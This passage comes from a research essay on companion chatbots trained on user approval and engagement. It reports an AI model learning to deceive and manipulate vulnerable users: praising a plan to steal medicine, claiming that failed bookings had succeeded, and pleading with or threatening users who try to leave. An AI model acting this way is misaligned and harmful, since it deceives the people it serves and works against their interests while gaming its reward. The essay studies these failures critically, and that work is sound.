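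They then trained the chatbot on rewards for helpfulness, safety and hearts at once, varying only the weight on hearts. In a live test, a moderate weight raised the rate of hearts by 9.7% and a heavy weight raised it by 28%, from about 100 per 100,000 messages to about 128. Scores from the helpfulness reward model fell by about 4% with the moderate weight and 16% with the heavy one.

The chatbot became more cheerful, but it also said goodbye more often. The share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8% with the heavy weight on hearts, and both heart-trained versions asked about half as many follow-up questions. People often leave a heart when they end a conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one, so the training increased farewells along with warmth. In one conversation, the heavily trained version wished a user well and said goodbye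 turn after turn while he typed gibberish.

Neither Chai's write-back label, which penalises farewells, nor Meta's hearts, which reward them, measures whether the user wanted to stop talking. Han and colleagues found the repeated goodbyes easy to reduce by lowering the weight on hearts. The effect on refusals matters more for companions. Users rarely put hearts on refusals, so the reward model marked them down even when refusing was right. The researchers could not filter this out and relied on the safety reward to counter it. The gains in hearts were largest in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship, where a user may badly want the chatbot to agree to something.

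In *CharacterFlywheel*, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) describe training a model for characters that people create and talk to on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Their stated goal was to increase the breadth and depth of user engagement, and they improved the model over 15 versions. The main reward came from trained annotators who compared two replies and picked the more engaging one. Other models predicted how users would react. Two of these, which predicted whether the user would give a thumbs-up and whether they would write again within ten minutes, also helped select replies for the next round of training.

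Unlike Chai's method, this one trains the model's weights on whether the user sends another message. A user who says good night and goes to sleep counts as not continuing. It is unclear how much this shapes the characters' replies, because the annotators' preferences came first and Nie and colleagues found user reactions noisy. Seven of the eight versions they released and tested increased engagement, by up to 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth. Each test lasted seven days, which was long enough to detect more chatting but too short to show whether anyone had become dependent.

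### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In late April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it made the model too agreeable. OpenAI said the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time.

In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI first blamed the problem on too much focus on short-term feedback. Its more detailed account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), says the update had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from ChatGPT. OpenAI considered this signal useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But the update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data, and OpenAI believed that together these changes weakened the main reward signal, which "had been holding sycophancy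 in check". It thought the user feedback had probably amplified the shift, because people sometimes favour agreeable answers.

OpenAI had seen cases in which a user's stored memory made sycophancy worse, but it had no evidence that memory increased sycophancy broadly.

OpenAI also relied on user approval when it decided to launch the new model. A small group of users had tried it and liked it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI's launch process had no test for sycophancy, and the company went ahead because the numbers were positive. It later called this the wrong decision. A trial that measures whether users like a model will tend to miss sycophancy that training has rewarded, because both favour answers that please users.

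This is the best-documented case of the problem in a widely used product, but it was not a controlled test. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and did not separate the effect of the thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from that of the other changes. It also did not report that the model singled out particular users. The episode supports the claim that training on user approval can help make a chatbot sycophantic, but not the stronger claim that it makes a chatbot manipulate vulnerable users.

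### How strongly approval favours agreement

If people nearly always preferred agreement, any training on their choices would produce a model that flatters users. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) tested for this preference in three public datasets where people had chosen between replies. The study used a language model to score how far each reply went along with the user, and to judge whether the user's claim deserved agreement.

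The preference for agreeable answers was weak on average. In Chatbot Arena, where the public votes for the better of two answers, the winning answer was more agreeable in 28.4% of pairs, less agreeable in 19.8%, and equally agreeable in the rest. The Community Alignment dataset, which drew annotators from five countries, showed almost no preference, at 15.8% against 14.3%. Much of the preference also appeared in cases where the user was right, so agreement was appropriate.

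The averages hide some sharp differences, though. When a user made an invalid claim about a moral or personal matter, Chatbot Arena voters favoured the more agreeable reply by 23.4 percentage points, while Community Alignment annotators slightly favoured the less agreeable one. For example, a user might wrongly insist that her sister is entirely to blame for a quarrel. A developer who trains a companion on votes like those in Chatbot Arena would reward it for taking her side.

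Bhattacharjee and colleagues also tested the effect of memory that OpenAI had been unsure about. They gave 14 language models a message that invited undeserved agreement, either alone or after a one-paragraph user profile. A profile that matched the user raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points on average, while a profile of someone else hardly changed it. The effect ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini, and it shrank when a long conversation separated the profile from the message.

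The users and their profiles were synthetic, so these rates do not come from real companions. The results show that stored information can increase sycophancy without further training, but not whether training on feedback can teach a model to use that information against the people it describes.

### An experiment with simulated users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested this directly in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that its developer had already trained to behave safely. Another language model played the user and rated each reply from 1 to 10.

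In each round of training, the chatbot, which had no instructions to deceive or manipulate, held a new batch of conversations with simulated users. The software treated the highest-rated sixteenth of these conversations as thumbs-ups and the lowest-rated sixteenth as thumbs-downs. Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, a method that learns from separate good and bad examples, then adjusted the model's weights, and the next round began with the updated model.

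The researchers built four settings:

- **Therapy talk:** a user describes a temptation, such as drinking or theft, and rates the chatbot highly if it encourages her.
- **Booking help:** a user asks for a flight or a table, the booking tool fails, and the user cannot see the error.
- **Advice on an action:** a user is unsure whether to try something risky, such as online gambling. If he does it, he enjoys it, and his later ratings rise.
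- **Political questions:** a user hints at his opinion and likes to hear it back.

When every user in a setting gave gameable feedback, harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme. In the therapy setting, a pharmacist with a gambling problem said she might sell medicine from work to buy lottery tickets. The trained model called the plan clever and advised her to keep an eye on the inventory so nobody would notice. In the booking setting, it claimed that failed bookings had succeeded, or asked whether the user really wanted to travel in such weather. In the advice setting, it left out the risks, and users took the harmful action far more often.

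Some of these behaviours fit the definition of manipulation better than others. Echoing a user's politics is sycophancy, and the user may notice it. Raising doubts about a trip to hide a failed booking fits well, because the model was rewarded for it and concealed its purpose, and any traveller who learned the reason would be annoyed. Encouraging the pharmacist is less obviously covert, because she can read what the model is urging her to do, but she cannot see that it would give a different user the opposite advice.

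Most people seeking help with a gambling habit would presumably not reward a chatbot for encouraging it, so Williams and colleagues mixed gameable users with others in the therapy-talk conversations. A short profile of each user stood in for the chatbot's memory. Gameable users had traits such as trusting the chatbot too readily, while the others came across as independent. The experiment's most important result is that even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

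### The arithmetic of targeting

A small group can shape what a model learns because a reply to one user need not affect the replies to others. Suppose that 2% of users are gameable and that an honest reply earns a reward of 0.8 from most people but only 0.2 from them. Validation earns 0.2 from most people and 0.9 from gameable users. The average rewards are:

- Honesty to everyone: 0.98 × 0.8 + 0.02 × 0.2 = 0.788
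- Validation of everyone: 0.98 × 0.2 + 0.02 × 0.9 = 0.214
- Honesty to most, validation of gameable users: 0.98 × 0.8 + 0.02 × 0.9 = 0.802

Flattering everyone would badly hurt the operator, and a developer would notice it at once. Flattering only targeted users raises average satisfaction by just 0.014 compared with honesty, an increase of less than 2%. On a dashboard, this would look like a slightly better model, but with a million users it would mean harmful advice to 20,000 of them.

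The way Williams and colleagues chose training examples may have helped the model find such a small gain. Their published algorithm ranks all the conversations in a batch together and keeps the top sixteenth (6.25%) as positive examples. With the rewards above, a conversation in which a gameable user receives validation scores 0.9 and ranks above every conversation with a satisfied ordinary user. Such conversations could make up 2% of the batch but almost a third of the positive examples.

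Targeting also requires the model to recognise whom it is talking to. If p is the chance that a particular user is gameable, validation pays when:

0.9p + 0.2(1 − p) > 0.2p + 0.8(1 − p)

This means p must be above about 0.46. If only 2% of users are gameable, a cue must be at least 42 times as common among them as among other users to meet that threshold. A trait shared by 84% of gameable users and 2% of the others would barely meet it.

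A single message rarely reveals that much, but a companion's months of notes about someone's moods and reactions might. A detailed user-affect model therefore makes targeting easier. Better information about users would also improve honest help, but under these training signals it increases the reward for exploiting them.

Milder behaviour needs much less evidence that a user is gameable. Suppose ordinary users barely mind a little flattery and give it 0.7 instead of 0.2, with the other rewards unchanged. Validation then has the higher expected reward once p passes 0.125, which requires a cue only seven times as common among gameable users as among ordinary ones. A model trained this way would gently flatter many people it was unsure about and save the worst encouragement for those it could confidently identify as gameable.

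### Safety data, filters and benchmarks

Williams and colleagues tried to prevent the harmful behaviour by mixing ordinary safety examples into every round of training. Even when these examples made up 75% of the data, they did little to reduce the harm in therapy conversations. They taught the model to refuse harmful requests in general, but the simulated users kept rewarding harmful replies in one particular situation.

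The researchers also had GPT-4o-mini remove conversations in which the chatbot behaved harmfully, regardless of the user's rating. They tried filtering with a simple instruction, a list of principles, and a five-point harm scale, as well as a version that turned the rejected conversations into examples of what to avoid. Filtering often helped, but no version worked well everywhere.

In therapy talk and political questions, the filter caught most of the bad conversations, but the model still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline ones that got through. In the booking setting, filtering stopped the outright lies, but the model learned to talk users out of booking instead. The filter missed this even though its instructions explained that users could not see the tool's errors. This behaviour was subtler than lying, and customers would be less likely to discover it.

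Standard tests hardly detected the change. One sycophancy test measures whether a model changes its answer to a quiz question when the user suggests another, and a related one measures whether it praises a poem or an argument more when the user says they like it. A toxicity test had models complete unfinished sentences. The trained models often scored about the same as the original, and when 2% of users were gameable, the difference disappeared. Adding safety data improved the scores but didn't fix the behaviour in therapy conversations, so a developer who relied on the scores would have been falsely reassured.

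The researchers also asked a model trained on therapy conversations with 10% gameable users to reason privately before it replied. When a profile suggested a gameable user, the model's reasoning usually justified the harmful advice as being for the user's own good and often included a willingness to deceive them for that purpose. This bears on whether such a system can have intent, because the written plan changed with the type of user. But the researchers needed an extreme prompt to draw out detailed reasons, and a model's written reasoning may not reflect what produced its answer. Williams and colleagues drew no firm conclusion about intent.

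### How far the simulation carries over to real companions

All the users in these experiments were language models following a script, and parts of the script were unrealistic. The booking tool always failed, and users who took up a risky habit reliably enjoyed it. Williams and colleagues concede this, but they set out to show that manipulation can emerge in plausible conditions, not to estimate how often it does. They think the 2% result makes realism less important, because manipulation can emerge even if only a few real users reward harmful replies. People do like validation, they judge advice before its consequences arrive, and they cannot see everything a chatbot does.

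That reply makes a persuasive case that gameable users exist, but a weaker one that they behave consistently. The simulated users repeatedly rewarded harmful responses, whereas a lonely person might give a thumbs-up one day and none the next. Such noisy feedback could slow or prevent the learning, a possibility the simulation leaves largely untested. The researchers did not train on real people because of cost and ethical problems. They point instead to a concurrent study by Jiaxin Wen and others, in which training on human evaluators' feedback led models to mislead those evaluators about factual and coding questions. That study involved real people, but the stakes were lower and there was no emotional bond.

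The main experiments used a model with 8 billion parameters. Williams and colleagues repeated the training with Google's Gemma 2 in three sizes, up to 27 billion parameters, and harmful behaviour rose sharply there as well, so the result is unlikely to be a quirk of one small model. These experiments are weaker evidence about the far more capable models of 2026, which may recognise vulnerable users more accurately but may also retain their safety training better.

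The conversations were also short, with one or two replies from the chatbot. In exploratory runs of up to ten turns, training became unstable and harm did not increase significantly. The researchers predict that better training methods will make long-term manipulation more effective. Companions talk with people for months, and the experiment does not show a model learning to isolate someone from her friends over that time.

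Telling a model that a user is gullible almost gives away who can be manipulated, which a real companion would have to work out for itself. So Williams and colleagues tried other cues. When the profiles differed only in favorite color, red for gameable users and blue for the others, the model learned to target gameable users even faster. The researchers suspect that the word "gullible" had made it more cautious. With no profile and only faint hints in the messages, the model struggled to target gameable users after one turn but managed after two. When the opening messages were identical, it had to learn from the conversation itself, and it behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with others.

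So the model does not need an explicit label of vulnerability. But half the users in these tests were gameable. With the illustrative rewards above, validation earns more on average when the chance that a user is gameable exceeds 46%. At 50%, a model with no information about its user would already score slightly higher by validating. At 2%, it would need strong evidence that the user was gameable before validation raised its expected reward. The experiments therefore show targeting of a tiny group with obvious cues and of a large group with subtle ones. Real companions would probably face a small group with subtle cues, though they would have far more conversation to learn from.

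*The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (2026), a paper on manipulation of vulnerable customers, describes an experiment by Sabour and colleagues in which GPT-4o acted as an adviser with a hidden objective. The odds that participants would choose the inferior option rose five- to eightfold, yet they still rated the advisers as helpful. The advisers had received their objective as an instruction, so the experiment did not test whether training produces manipulation. It does suggest that people may give a thumbs-up to advice that has worked against them, and training on approval would then reward that advice.

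*The Customer Never Sees the Goal* cites a study by Akbulut and colleagues, with 10,101 participants, which found that how often a model tries to manipulate does not reliably predict how well it manipulates. A companion could therefore learn manipulative replies from its training signal and still fail to change what most of its users do.

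## What do deployed companions do to keep people talking?

In *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI* (Karpas, 2026), Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School says he studies farewells because a user who says goodbye has made her wishes unusually clear, so the companion's reply is a good place to look for pressure. In a preliminary study of three apps, his team found that nearly a quarter of users announced they were leaving, and did so more often after longer conversations.

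### What six apps replied to a goodbye

In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oguz-Uguralp and Kaan-Uguralp said goodbye to six apps (PolyBuzz, Talkie, Replika, Character.AI, Chai and Flourish) and collected 200 replies from each. Each test conversation ran for four exchanges and ended with a line such as "I think I'll log off now." They used a new account or a fresh conversation every time so the app could not draw on earlier chats. They chose the goodbyes from a prepared list, so the audit measures how apps answer a standard farewell, not how often real users receive such answers.

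Two of the researchers then sorted the replies by hand and identified six tactics:

| Tactic | What the companion does | Example | Share of manipulative replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premature exit | Suggests the user is leaving too soon | "You're leaving already?" | 34% |
| Emotional neglect | Claims that leaving will hurt it | "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 21% |
| Pressure to respond | Demands an answer | "You're just going to leave?" | 20% |
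| Fear of missing out | Hints at something the user has yet to hear | "I want to say one more thing." | 16% |
| Restraint | Acts as if the user needs permission | Grabs her arm: "No, you're not going." | 13% |
| Ignoring the goodbye | Carries on as if she had not said it | Continues the previous topic | 3% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because some replies used two tactics.

Published figures for the overall rate of manipulative replies differ. An early abstract gave 43%, and Harvard Gazette's *'I exist solely for you, remember?'* (2025) reported more than 37%. The latest abstract of *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, 2026) gives "over one-third". That fits the full paper's figure of 37.4%, an average for five apps that excludes Flourish, a mental health and wellness app that produced no manipulative replies. Across all six apps, the rate was 31%.

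The share of replies that used at least one tactic also varied widely among the five apps: 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.AI and 13.5% for Chai.

Some of the replies are mild. The largest category, premature exit, includes lines like "You're leaving already?", which a friend might well say without manipulating anyone. Without that category, about a quarter of the replies from the five apps would still count as manipulative.

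### Whether the replies keep people in the chat

The researchers next tested whether these lines change what people do. They preregistered their experiments, publishing the analysis plan before collecting data. In the first, 1,161 paid participants talked for 15 minutes with Jessie, a chatbot the researchers built on OpenAI's GPT-4. The software then displayed an instruction to say goodbye. Jessie replied with either a plain farewell or one of five manipulative lines from the audit, assigned at random. Participants could then leave or keep chatting for up to ten minutes.

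The last column of this table comes from a separate experiment, in which other people read an exchange of this kind and rated how likely they would be to quit the app.

| Reply to the goodbye | Further messages | Further seconds in the chat | Intention to quit (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| Fear of missing out | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
| Restraint | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
| Pressure to respond | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
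| Premature exit | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
| Emotional neglect | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |

Every tactic kept people talking longer than a plain farewell did. De Freitas and colleagues summarise the largest effect as a 14-fold increase in messages. The multiple is high mainly because hardly anyone wrote again after a plain farewell. Promising one more thing gained Jessie between three and four extra messages and less than a minute and a half of extra time.

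Many of those extra messages were further attempts to leave, though a company that counted messages would record them as engagement. The researchers read 250 conversations in which participants kept writing after a manipulative line, and in three-quarters of them the participant repeated that they wanted to go. About 43% answered politely, including some whom Jessie had just "grabbed" by the arm. One offered to come back after eight in the evening.

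Participants also rated how they felt when they read Jessie's reply. The researchers used these ratings in a mediation analysis, which checks whether a tactic changed a feeling and whether people with more of that feeling stayed longer. Curiosity accounted for part of the effect of the "one more thing" line. Anger accounted for some of the extra messages and words under all five tactics, but not for extra time, which suggests that annoyed people sent a quick retort and left. Neither enjoyment nor guilt explained why people stayed.

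The mediation results are weaker evidence than the randomized comparison, because the experiment did not randomly assign feelings and participants reported theirs only after the chat ended. But a second experiment, with 1,160 people, supports the role of curiosity. The "one more thing" line raised average curiosity from about 51 to 68 on a 100-point scale, while enjoyment stayed at about 57. People stayed longer without expecting to enjoy it more, which is a reason to call the line manipulative rather than merely charming.

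The finding on guilt may not apply to real companions. Participants had known Jessie for 15 minutes and had no reason to feel they were abandoning her. A user who has said good night to the same character for a year might respond differently to "I need you", and the experiments cannot show how.

### What the company risks

The column on quitting is based on responses from 1,137 people who read a short exchange on an imaginary app called Companiona. They judged all five tactics more manipulative than a neutral sign-off. Restraint and emotional neglect also made them much more inclined to quit, to warn others and to hold the company legally liable. Pressure to respond made them more inclined to quit and to warn others, but not to hold the company liable.

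The "one more thing" line kept people in the chat longest, yet it did not detectably worsen any of these measures. A company that tested several farewells and compared extra messages with complaints would probably choose this one, even if nobody there had thought about manipulation. People may see through the tactic, though, and De Freitas adds in the 2026 abstract that curiosity does less to keep them talking when they perceive an intent to manipulate them.

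These are stated intentions about a fictional product. Someone with no attachment to Companiona can easily say she would delete it, and the companies' real losses from such replies are unknown.

### People who tried to leave

The experiments used strangers and short chats. *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, a University of Washington study from September 2026, instead examined established relationships. Yixin Chen and Alexis Hiniker interviewed 16 people, nearly all aged 18 to 25, who had been in a romantic relationship with an AI companion. Thirteen also shared parts of their chat histories. The companions included characters on Character.AI and Replika, as well as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek.

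Several participants described companions that asked for care. When one man told ChatGPT that he was tired of studying, it replied that it wondered whether he would stop talking to it once his life improved. He dropped the subject of his studies and asked what was worrying it. Another participant's companion kept asking her whether she really loved him and would not accept her answer.

Leaving altogether could be harder. A woman who had decided to delete Replika after her exams had a farewell conversation that made her doubt the decision. Another participant told a Character.AI companion that she wanted to break up, and it threatened to kill itself. She knew it was not a person, but the exchange frightened her enough to put her off trying another such relationship.

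One app gave a participant a fixed number of free messages a day. When she and her companion quarrelled, he would block her until she won him back. Making up with him soon used up her free messages, and then she had to pay.

Chen and Hiniker call such behaviour "relationship-based deceptive patterns". They define these as interface patterns that exploit the human impulse to build and maintain relationships, so that users act in the product's interest rather than their own. The category is older than language models and includes characters in children's apps who urge the child to tap something.

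The study describes in detail what such pressure is like but cannot show how common it is. Participants came from Reddit, RedNote and Discord, some had already posted publicly about their relationships, and they chose which excerpts to share. *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (2026) has the same design and seems to report on the same 16 people, so it should not count as a second sample.

A study led by Carnegie Mellon University looked at people who struggled to disengage from AI companions. According to IBTimes UK's *AI Breakups Are Leaving People Totally Shattered*, the researchers analysed 2,782 Reddit posts and interviewed 16 people. They use the term "addictive intimacy" for relationships in which the qualities that make a companion rewarding also make it hard to leave. On this account, a companion may keep someone from leaving just by being patient and always available, without ever pleading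 with them to stay.

People who leave an app easily rarely post about it, so a sample of those who struggled cannot show what share of users have trouble leaving. Larger collections of posts have the same problem. *Frictionless Love* (2026) searched 248,830 posts from seven Reddit communities for signs of behavioural addiction, including failed attempts to quit, but it covered only people who chose to write about their companions.

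IBTimes UK also describes a Danish man, Martin, who tried to break up with Quinn, a character on a role-play site. Quinn answered with lines such as "Keep me anyway" and dismissed his question about whether staying was healthy. Martin knew software had generated the words but still felt that someone he loved was begging him. After the breakup he cried, slept badly and struggled to breathe.

Companion platforms offer little help to users who want to leave. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026) found that no major companion platform had built a deliberate ending into its service, such as a farewell the user could choose.

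### Deliberate design

The simplest explanation for all this is that companies put it there, and in some cases they plainly did. *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (2026) describes a pop-up that Character.AI showed to people deleting their accounts, which reminded them of "the love that we shared". This was fixed text in the interface, not something a language model generated during a chat, so somebody at the company must have approved it. UBC News' *Are you addicted to your AI chatbot?* (2026), which covers the same research, also suggests that chatbot design is partly to blame for addictive use.

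Engineers also have to build message limits and levels that users unlock. A dark pattern is a design that steers users towards what the company wants. *Playing Games with My Heart* evaluated the five most popular companion apps and found substantial dark patterns in all five, aimed at raising revenue and engagement.

The claim that companies also scripted the pleading in conversations needs more evidence. Chen and Hiniker write that companions "are designed to hold onto their users", but they had only the companions' replies and users' accounts. An operator's hidden instructions to its model would be better evidence. If they told the companion to discourage users from leaving, that would settle the question for that app. Records of product tests could show the same thing less directly, for example if a company had compared several farewells and chosen the one that kept people talking longest.

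None of Flourish's 200 replies was manipulative, so its true rate is probably below 1.5%, and companions can clearly respond to a goodbye without manipulation. Some people also take this result as evidence that other apps manipulate users by design. De Freitas and colleagues attribute the difference to Flourish's focus on wellness, but Flourish may also use a different language model, different training data or a more restrained persona. A comparison with one app cannot separate these explanations.

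### Training on engagement

A companion could also have learned to discourage users from leaving, without anyone asking for this, if its developer rewarded replies that got another message. Jessie's results suggest that pleading would earn that reward, at least with strangers, because every manipulative line drew more messages than a plain goodbye.

The ranking of the apps fits this explanation less well. Chai had the lowest rate of the five, even though the training label it published in 2023 counted the last reply of every conversation as a failure, which would suggest a higher rate. Chai may have changed its method since then, and the researchers tested it through an API, which may not behave exactly like the app.

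Only developers can run the test that would settle whether engagement training makes companions plead with users who say goodbye. They would train one copy of a model on engagement and another on a signal that does not penalise farewells, then send both the same goodbyes. If only the first pleaded, engagement training would be the cause. Many companies also keep earlier versions of their models, so an investigator with access could check whether pleading became more frequent after a particular round of training.

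### Lines borrowed from fiction

Language models learn from large amounts of text, including romance novels and fan fiction in which a stock character grabs a departing lover's arm and says "No, you're not going." A model asked to play a lover may produce lines like this because they are what usually comes next in a story.

The makers of the general-purpose chatbots in the Washington study did not sell them mainly as romantic partners, yet Claude or Gemini thanked one user as "my human partner" at the end of an essay, and DeepSeek insisted to another that it truly existed. A plan to sell romance is an unlikely cause of such replies, though the companies could still have trained the chatbots in ways that encourage attachment. Raffaele Ciriello of the University of Sydney told IBTimes UK that chatbots generate replies from learned patterns and do not consciously choose to reject anyone.

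To find out why a commercial companion app pleads with users who say goodbye, researchers could give the same characters and goodbyes to a model that was not trained on user reactions. If that model pleaded as often as the app, the text it learned from would be enough to explain the behaviour. If it pleaded less often, something the company added later must account for the rest.

### Role-play that users asked for

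Some users want drama from their companions. *Negotiating Relationships with ChatGPT* (2026), which draws on 13 interviews, 43 survey responses and more than 41,000 Reddit posts and comments, examines the strategies people use to steer their companions. A user who has spent weeks shaping a companion into a jealous lover may be pleased when it objects to her leaving the chat.

The suicide threat in the Washington study probably belongs partly here. Another user had created the companion as a dark character, based on a figure in a book who had a mental illness. The woman who received the threat had not read the book and had taken him for a gentleman, so she did not expect it.

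Role-play may also have inflated the audit's rate of manipulative replies. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI, the researchers talked to randomly selected popular characters. If possessive characters attract more users, a popularity list will show newcomers more of them, and the app will become clingier without any change to its language model. That cannot explain the result for Replika, where the researchers set up a new profile for each conversation and still found manipulative replies to 31% of their goodbyes.

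To test this explanation, researchers could use the same app and change only the character, from a jealous boyfriend to a calm friend. They could also step out of the story and ask the companion to stop. Two women in the Washington study objected when their companions kept turning conversations towards sex. One companion apologised and then started again, and the other said that sexuality was part of his nature. Even if a user requested the behaviour at first, that request does not justify continuing it after the user asks the companion to stop.

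These explanations can all be partly true of the same app. A model might pick up "please don't go" from novels, produce it more often after training on continued chats, and keep producing it because the company sees the engagement figures and leaves it alone. The fix depends on the mix of causes, because deleting an instruction would remove a scripted line but not one the model learned in training.

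### Whether the companions were adapting

None of these explanations requires a companion to have any information about its user. In the audit, the apps had four short exchanges to draw on and usually no earlier history, so the manipulative replies were close to default behaviour. In the second Jessie experiment, the "one more thing" line worked as well after 5 minutes as after 15. The tactic seems to rely on a curiosity that most people share, and a detailed user-affect model would add little.

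The Washington interviews include accounts that come closer to showing adaptation. One participant said her Replika had changed as it learned about her, which made her fond of it. Another said her companion wrote to her "knowing the context of my life". When she visited the city where her boyfriend lived, her phone showed notifications from the companion asking why she was with someone else. That companion was clearly using what she had told it. But remembering such details can make a jealous character's messages more specific without making them any better at keeping her talking. No one compared the messages with those the companion would have sent to a user with a different history.

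Researchers could set up such a comparison fairly simply by creating several accounts on one app and varying how they react during the first few dozen farewells. On one account, they would stay whenever the companion expressed hurt. On another, they would stay only when it promised a secret, and on a third they would always leave. They would then send the same goodbye from every account. If the first account began to receive more guilt-tripping and the second more promises of secrets, while the third got a simple good night, the companion would be adapting its pressure to the user. If all three received the same mixture, the pleading would still be a problem, but an ordinary audit of new accounts could detect it.

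## How can a mistaken picture of a user reinforce itself?

A companion AI adapts to a user based on its record of her, which can be wrong. Suppose she has spent Saturday moving furniture and writes, "Exhausted. Not up for much tonight." The software mistakes her tiredness for distress and saves the note "Withdrawn, low mood." On Sunday she writes, "Hey, I'm back." With the note in its prompt, the language model answers, "I know things have felt heavy lately. How are you holding up?" She hadn't thought of things as heavy, but now she looks for a reason and mentions that work has been dull for months. The software adds another note about low mood. Sunday's note looks like independent confirmation of Saturday's, although Saturday's note prompted the question that led to it.

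The software's mistake can reinforce itself even if her mood never changes. *Memory Bear AI Memory Science Engine for Multimodal Affective Intelligence* (2026), a technical report on the Memory Bear system, describes a design in which stored emotional background changes how the software reads a message. A system without that background might classify "I guess that's fine" as neutral or mildly positive, while a system with it might read the same words differently. Friends read each other this way, and it usually helps. But if the background comes from Saturday's mistake, the software may take Monday's "fine" for resignation and store that too, so that a single misreading counts as evidence twice.

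This loop runs through the companion's memory. It can take minutes or days, affects one user, and doesn't change the language model's weights. In a slower loop, a companion changes how its users talk, and the developer trains the next version on those conversations. Deleting a wrong note can interrupt the first loop but doesn't change what a retrained model has learned.

### The loop in numbers

A toy model shows how much depends on the companion's replies. Mood runs from −1 to 1 and changes each turn as follows:

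mood next turn = 0.5 × mood + b × stored estimate − 0.1

Half of the user's mood carries over from one turn to the next, and the −0.1 represents a steady drag such as a dull job. The companion bases its reply on the stored estimate, and b sets how strongly that reply affects her mood. When b is positive, a record of sadness brings sombre replies that lower her mood further, whereas a negative b means the replies raise it. All these numbers are illustrative.

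If the estimate simply follows her mood, she settles at −0.1 / (0.5 − b):

| Companion's replies | b | Mood settles at |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore the estimate | 0 | −0.2 |
| Mirror it | 0.3 | −0.5 |
| Mildly counter it | −0.2 | about −0.14 |

Her mood starts at −0.2, and mirroring lowers it to −0.26, then −0.31, then −0.35. No single step would alarm someone reading the chat. If b were 0.5 or more, her mood would keep falling until it reached the bottom of the scale. Mirroring also magnifies good moods. With a steady lift of +0.1 in place of the drag, a b of 0.3 would raise her resting mood from +0.2 to +0.5.

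The estimate in the table is accurate, so the loop can lower her mood even without a misreading. A single misreading has only a temporary effect. If the software once estimates her mood at −0.6 when it is −0.2, mirroring lowers it to −0.38 on the next turn instead of −0.26. Once the estimate tracks her mood again, it still settles at −0.5. A smoothed estimate like DyAffect's would delay this but not change where her mood settles.

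A mistake that stays in the record has a larger effect. Suppose the estimate remains at −0.6 whatever she writes. With mirroring, her mood settles at −0.56. The record began 0.4 too low and is now only 0.04 too low, because her mood has moved towards it. A developer who compared the two at that point would find almost no error. With mild countering, the same stuck estimate would leave her mood at +0.04, and the error would be obvious.

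The model leaves out most of a person's life, including sleep, friends and good news. It treats b as fixed, although the same reply might comfort one user and depress another. Acknowledging sadness often helps people, and relentless cheerfulness can make a grieving person feel worse, so a reply that seems to counter a low mood may deepen it. Users can also object, correct the companion or close the app. Nobody has measured b for a real companion, and it could well be close to zero for most people.

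### Misreadings that stay in the record

There is some evidence that stored information about a user changes how a model reads emotion. In *The Personalization Trap*, a study from Amazon, Fang, Xu and colleagues (2025) gave 15 language models a standard test of emotional understanding, with and without a user profile in memory. The questions were about other people's feelings, such as how Kevin feels when he unexpectedly gets a promotion, so the user's circumstances should have made no difference. The researchers also removed nine questions whose answers might reasonably vary with a person's background.

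Accuracy changed significantly in 11 of the 15 models, usually for the worse. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's accuracy fell from 91% without a profile to 80% with a privileged user's profile and 77% with a disadvantaged user's. Some of the other significant changes were smaller than one percentage point, and one model improved. Because the profiles described wealth, family and connections rather than moods, the study supports the general idea that a stored record can distort a reading, but not the particular case of Saturday's note.

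A wrong reading does less damage if later messages correct it. *MemEmo* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested five memory systems on this, using generated conversations of about 2,000 turns. The systems made the right decision about whether to update a user's emotional record in between 1% and 26% of cases. The best system scored 0.25 at detecting new messages that contradicted the record, on a scale where 1 means catching every contradiction with no false alarms.

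Guessing would get about half of yes-or-no decisions right, so the low scores suggest that the systems often failed to make needed updates. When the language model received the whole conversation instead of a memory system's extracts, its combined score for handling conflicts was 0.91, compared with 0.06 to 0.28 for the memory systems. Most of the loss therefore seems to occur when the memory systems select what to keep and retrieve.

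These figures depend heavily on the grader, which was GPT-4o-mini. Human graders scored the memory systems much higher on conflicts, at 0.41 to 0.47, but still below half marks. At least five of the paper's authors also worked on MemOS, the system that did best at detecting conflicts.

*Before Bringing It Up* (2026) describes a case in which a companion's emotional record of a user was out of date. The user had worried about an exam for two weeks, and the companion's memory still held notes about her sleeplessness and fear of failing. She then wrote that the exam had gone well and she wanted to celebrate. When a procedure made the model reconsider its use of memory, its reply mentioned the recent tension without naming her specific worries. Both automated judges preferred that reply to the one written without the procedure.

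Holding back can also go wrong. When another user wrote that he was sleeping badly and was frustrated by "that thing", both judges preferred the ordinary reply. A companion may need its notes to work out what "that thing" is. These are individual cases chosen as illustrations, and the judges assessed only the replies, not how any user felt afterwards.

### How memory affects agreement

Researchers have tested the next link, from the record to the reply, much more thoroughly. However, most of these tests measure whether a model that has a record of a user agrees too readily with her beliefs and preferences. Such agreement is related to mirroring her mood but may have different causes.

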